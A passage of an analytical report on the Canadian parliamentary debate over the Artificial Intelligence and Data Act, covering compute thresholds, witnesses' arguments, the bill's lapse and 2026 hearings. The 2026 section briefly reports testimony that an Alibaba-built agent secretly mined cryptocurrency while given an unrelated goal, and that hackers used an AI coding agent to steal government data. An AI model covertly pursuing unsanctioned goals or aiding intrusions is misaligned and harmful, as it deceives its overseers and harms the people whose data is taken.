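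According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below Bengio's starting figure, so a Canadian registry that had kept that figure would not have included them.

Better algorithms are the main reason a compute threshold would have needed revising. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer in late 2026 could use roughly 5 × 10²³ operations to match the performance that had taken 10²⁶ three years earlier. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger would have had to fall by the same factor. It would then have covered many models that were ordinary by 2026 standards, and industry would have complained about breadth again. A threshold meant to catch only the leading models could have stayed higher, but it would have let through models as capable as those that had worried the witnesses.

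Gagné was therefore right that compute alone was a poor trigger, and Harris was right to keep the threshold figure out of the statute. Bengio had also allowed for the threshold to change, but a regulator who hears only from developers above it may not learn that dangerous models have appeared below it. Tessari L'Allié's list of capabilities would have helped because it did not depend on a model's size, although someone would still have had to test smaller models to find out which had those capabilities.

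American legislators were still working on the same problem in 2026, when *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, a Center for Data Innovation commentary on a draft bill in Congress, called for a "dynamic" compute threshold that would keep pace with frontier AI.

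## Was an imperfect law better than starting again?

Members also asked witnesses who wanted AIDA changed whether the bill was worth passing even if their changes were not made. Harris and Bengio said it was. The bill's strongest critics wanted Parliament to take AIDA out of C-27 and start again with proper public consultation. The bill died in January 2025, and Canada still had no AI statute when Bengio and Tessari L'Allié returned to the committee in March 2026.

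### The case for passing the bill

In December 2023, the Conservative member Ed Fast asked witnesses at the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology whether AIDA should go ahead, assuming the minister's amendments passed. Harris said the bill was "significantly better than nothing". He still saw serious problems with it, but he liked the rules for general-purpose systems and the duty to shut down harmful ones. His main reason for supporting it was that he did not want Canada to reach 2024, 2025 or 2026 with no law at all. Two months later, Bengio told the committee that an imperfect law with adaptable regulations was better than no law or a long postponement.

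Between them, the two witnesses relied on five claims:

1. AI systems with dangerous capabilities may arrive within a few years.
2. Enforcement would begin only about two years after Parliament passed the act.
3. The government could revise the regulations later as the technology changed.
4. Until rules are mandatory, the least careful companies have an advantage.
5. A new bill would take years.

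If the forecasts of dangerous AI within a few years were even roughly right, the two-year wait was a strong reason to start early. But Harris expected AIDA to come into force in 2026, so passing it quickly would still have left Canada without enforceable rules in 2024 and 2025. Bengio's registry was meant to fill that gap. Without something like it, there was some truth in the critic Bianca Wylie's claim that nothing substantial would happen if the bill became law the next day.

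The claim about later revision was true of the high-impact classes, which cabinet could change. But only Parliament could change some of the features critics disliked most: the definition of harm, the exclusion of federal institutions and the commissioner's place within ISED.

Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party shared Bengio's concern that voluntary codes favour careless companies, and gave an example from his work on the right to repair. He said Parliament had settled for a voluntary agreement with the car industry, which some companies, including Tesla until recently, would not sign.

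A later example came from David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who had led a safety evaluation team at Anthropic. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that Anthropic had once planned never to release a model it could not prove was safe, but had dropped that commitment two weeks before he testified (*Evidence, Number 027*, 2026). By his account, the company could no longer prove its models safe, and it believed that stopping alone would destroy the business without helping anyone. This supports Bengio's argument well, because the pressure affected a company that had tried to be careful.

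The claim that a new bill would take years had weaker support. Harris said he got the timeline from people working on AIDA, who had an obvious interest in seeing it pass, and he acknowledged that it might be wrong. Jean-François Gagné also expected starting again to take a long time, but he told Fast that members should keep working on the bill and not pass it in its current form. Jennifer Quaid, who supported passage, pointed out that changes to competition law were moving "at lightning speed" while the AI bill sat for months. The delay therefore depended partly on the government's priorities.

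### The case for starting again

Rick Perkins disliked passing an imperfect bill because Parliament usually takes five to ten years to revisit a law. He also called the bill a blank cheque for the department, which could shape future policy without Parliament's approval. He wanted the act to set out general principles for all AI, as the Canada Health Act does for public health insurance.

These objections are hard to satisfy together. Detailed rules in the act would go out of date while Parliament was busy with other things, but leaving the details to regulations would give the department the freedom Perkins feared. Bengio and Perkins both wanted an act based on principles, but Bengio wanted it to let regulators adapt quickly, while Perkins wanted the principles to constrain them.

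Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher at the University of Toronto, proposed reducing the problem by having a parliamentary committee review AIDA regularly, starting a year after it came into force (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 111*, 2024). The minister would have had 90 days to respond with changes to the law or regulations. This would have given Parliament a fixed date for returning to the subject, though the government could still have ignored the committee's advice.

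Jim Balsillie, who had helped build the company behind the BlackBerry phone and later founded the Centre for Digital Rights, went further at the same meeting. He wanted a "complete restart", with ISED no longer drafting alone, and said that "no legislation is better than bad legislation". He was less absolute under questioning, saying that Canada needed to regulate AI soon and that comprehensive amendments could make the text acceptable. But he considered the way the government had drafted the bill undemocratic, and thought amendments could not repair that.

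Balsillie also said that members who focused on existential harms were "buying into industry's gaslighting". He said such harms were impossible to quantify or identify, and that talk of them drew attention away from mass surveillance, misinformation and unfair markets. This is a reasonable worry about how a committee spends its time, but AIDA's high-impact classes all concerned present uses of AI. His claim also does not fit the largest companies' testimony a week earlier, when they objected to the breadth of those rules. Bengio had put disinformation first among his concerns.

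### Present harms and missing consultation

Erica Ifill wanted AIDA to be a separate bill so that Parliament could look more closely at how AI was already affecting people. She cited a 2019 American federal study in which some facial recognition systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. She also objected that national security and law enforcement agencies would be exempt. Céline Castets-Renard, who supported the bill, agreed that AIDA could regulate companies that sold facial recognition to the police but not how the police used it. Passing AIDA quickly would therefore have done little about some of the harms that worried Ifill most.

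Two witnesses who were concerned about the workers who prepare data for AI systems disagreed about whether to start again. Ana Brandusescu, who researches AI governance at McGill University, wanted several departments to write a new act together, covering both government and business. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 102* (2023), she also asked for protection for whistle-blowers and for data workers, some of whom had suffered serious psychological harm. Alexandre Shee, an AI company executive at the same meeting, described a 15-year-old in Pakistan who did such work for as little as one cent a task, but he wanted Parliament to pass AIDA, with an added duty on companies to disclose how they obtained and labelled their data.

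Wylie, a partner at the consultancy Digital Public, rejected the idea of a general AI law. She said AI raises different problems in a hospital, a restaurant and a day care, and the ministries already responsible for those places should deal with them. Ashley Casovan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals replied that some systems do not fit neatly under one ministry. An AI system used in health care, for example, might also raise questions of consumer protection, so she said somebody had to be accountable for the whole. Casovan had signed a letter in April 2023 urging the government to move ahead with AIDA, and she now thought Canada was moving "way too slowly".

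The two main parties disagreed about how much consultation there had been. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, cited more than 300 meetings with universities, companies, privacy experts and consumer groups. Perkins said that these had all come after the government introduced the bill, and that 216 were "basically with big business" and 28 with academics. By February, Turnbull could also cite 86 witnesses, 20 committee meetings and 59 written briefs, with two years of consultation on the regulations to follow. In most of this consultation, people were responding to a bill whose basic design the government had already chosen.

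In a document that Masse read to the committee, the Assembly of First Nations said the government had drafted the bill without the consultation and cooperation required by the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Members agreed to ask the minister which First Nations he had consulted. Balsillie said First Nations intended to challenge the bill in court. Quaid had warned that businesses and provinces might fight for years over whether Ottawa had the power to regulate AI at all. These disputes could have delayed the law from taking effect even if Parliament had passed the bill quickly.

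### Did ISED fund the bill's champions?

Balsillie argued that ISED had a conflict of interest because it was writing rules for AI while investing in and promoting the industry. He said its spending included funds for the AI projects of "champions of AIDA such as Professor Bengio". He did not give the amount or name the projects.

Bengio's connection to the government was public. His institute, Mila, was one of three at the centre of the federal government's pan-Canadian AI strategy. In his opening statement he mentioned Mila and his role on the government's AI advisory council, but not Mila's federal funding. Elissa Strome, who ran the national strategy and sat on the council, told the committee that council members had discussed AIDA. In December, Turnbull had said that the bill began with recommendations from the minister's AI advisory committee.

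Nobody at the February meeting answered Balsillie's charge. Turnbull spoke soon afterwards and defended the consultation but did not mention the funding. Bengio, who had testified nine days earlier, was not there to reply.

Bengio had already argued that the regulator should not be under a single ministry, because ISED's mission was economic growth through technology and AI also raised questions of national security and foreign affairs. A witness trying to please the department would have had little reason to say this, so the charge is weaker as an attack on him. But Balsillie's complaint about ISED does not depend on Bengio's motives. When a department helps fund an expert's institute, takes advice from that expert and then benefits from the expert's support for its bill, Parliament has good reason to want advice from elsewhere too.

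### Where the two sides agreed

Many legal scholars wanted a law quickly for reasons that had little to do with catastrophe. Quaid said companies would follow their economic interests until the law required otherwise, and that delay was "just not an option". Catherine Régis, who had been calling for binding rules for five years, thought clear standards at home would give Canada more influence in international talks. Ignacio Cofone said many of AI's harms were local, so Canada would benefit from its own rules even if other countries did nothing.

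Almost everyone also wanted the regulator to be more independent, whether or not they wanted the bill to pass (see table).

| Witness | What to do with AIDA | Who should regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Pass it, with additions | A body outside any single ministry |
| Tessari L'Allié | Pass it, with changes | A body like the nuclear safety commission, or a commissioner overseen by Parliament |
| Quaid | Pass it | An agency like the Competition Bureau |
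| Régis | Pass it, with improvements | A commissioner independent of ISED |
| Ifill | Make it a separate bill | A commissioner independent of the minister |
| Tessono | Separate it and consult the public | A commissioner appointed by cabinet, with power to audit and fine |
| Balsillie | Restart | An officer of Parliament, perhaps within the Privacy Commissioner's office |
| Wylie | Remove it from C-27 | Existing ministries, with no AI commissioner |

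The witnesses agreed more on the problem than on the solution. Bengio admitted that he did not know how to set up such a body. Quaid's model was the Competition Bureau, which enforces the law independently but is administratively part of ISED. Balsillie wanted something stronger. Even so, the government could have met a demand shared by supporters and critics by moving the commissioner out of the department. This would not have satisfied those who objected to the lack of consultation, but it would have removed one of their main reasons for opposing the bill.

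### How the bill died

Lightbound closed the hearings on C-27 on 14 February 2024. He asked members to submit amendments by 14 March and planned to start going through the bill clause by clause in April. The committee had not reported the bill back to the House when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. Prorogation ended the session, and the bill lapsed because it had not passed.

AIDA's critics stopped a law they considered bad but did not get the careful new draft they had asked for. The privacy acts in C-27 died as well. Brandusescu had wanted Parliament to remove AIDA and go ahead with the rest of the bill, which might have saved the privacy acts.

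### Back before the committee in 2026

The industry committee began a new study of AI on 9 March 2026 under a new chair, the Liberal Ben Carr. By then the government had appointed a minister for AI, created the Canadian AI Safety Institute and promised a national strategy. Tessari L'Allié called the progress since his 2024 testimony "baby steps". He still broadly supported what had been in C-27 but now wanted much more.

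He asked for an immediate moratorium on the latest AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. He said hackers had used one, Anthropic's Claude Code, to break into Mexican government systems and steal data on more than 100 million people. Another, built by the Chinese company Alibaba, had secretly mined cryptocurrency although its engineers had given it an unrelated goal. He also wanted Canada to start talks on an international treaty, monitor agents on its networks, develop ways to shut down dangerous ones and plan for attacks on critical infrastructure.

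The moratorium would have been hard to limit to dangerous systems. His list of unacceptable capabilities included creating other AI systems without permission, but he told members that agents often do this simply because a team works better than a single agent. A ban could therefore have covered ordinary programming tools. Canada also had little control over the developers because, as Duvenaud noted, nearly all the leading laboratories were in the United States.

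Tessari L'Allié now wanted a broad public debate about jobs, because the government still had a few years to prepare. On safety, he said the government would have to act first and explain later, a position that would have alarmed AIDA's critics. A government that does this may lose the public support it needs to keep a costly policy in place, and he did not say how it would avoid that.

Bengio appeared two weeks later and made a narrower request. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that companies should be open about how they manage risk and should show that their systems will not cause harms that scientists can anticipate (*Evidence, Number 029*, 2026). He said laws in California, New York and the European Union followed this model, and he wanted Canada to coordinate its rules with other middle powers, such as Britain and the EU countries.

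How strict this would be depends on what counts as showing that a system is safe. Bengio told the same meeting that companies cannot mathematically guarantee how their systems will behave, so he presumably had a lower standard in mind. He also said the European code of practice mostly consisted of things companies were already doing. A Canadian law on that model would be fairly easy to comply with but require less of companies than the permits he had proposed in 2024.

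Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warned members against reviving C-27, which he said had always felt like a rushed response to pressure "to do something on AI". He wanted a modern privacy law first, and then an AI transparency act, which would make companies publish their policies, disclose which works they used to train language models, and report government requests about users or the removal of content. As an example, he cited the public concern over OpenAI and the person responsible for the Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia. He said a minister should not have to meet executives to learn when a company bans an account or contacts the police.

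Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria and an adviser to Balsillie's Centre for Digital Rights, disagreed with Geist about a general law. He found it hard to imagine Canada managing without one, whether or not it was called AIDA. He wanted it to ban the most manipulative systems, require risk assessments for high-risk ones and give people a way to challenge automated decisions. He said the Privacy Commissioner was already using existing law to investigate ChatGPT, the chatbot Grok and the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

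The government had held another consultation, a 30-day "sprint" on its AI strategy that drew about 10,000 responses. Geist credited the government with publishing the raw data and the experts' reports, but he thought its summaries emphasised what it had wanted to hear. Critics had made a similar complaint about AIDA, although this time the government had asked the public before announcing its plans.
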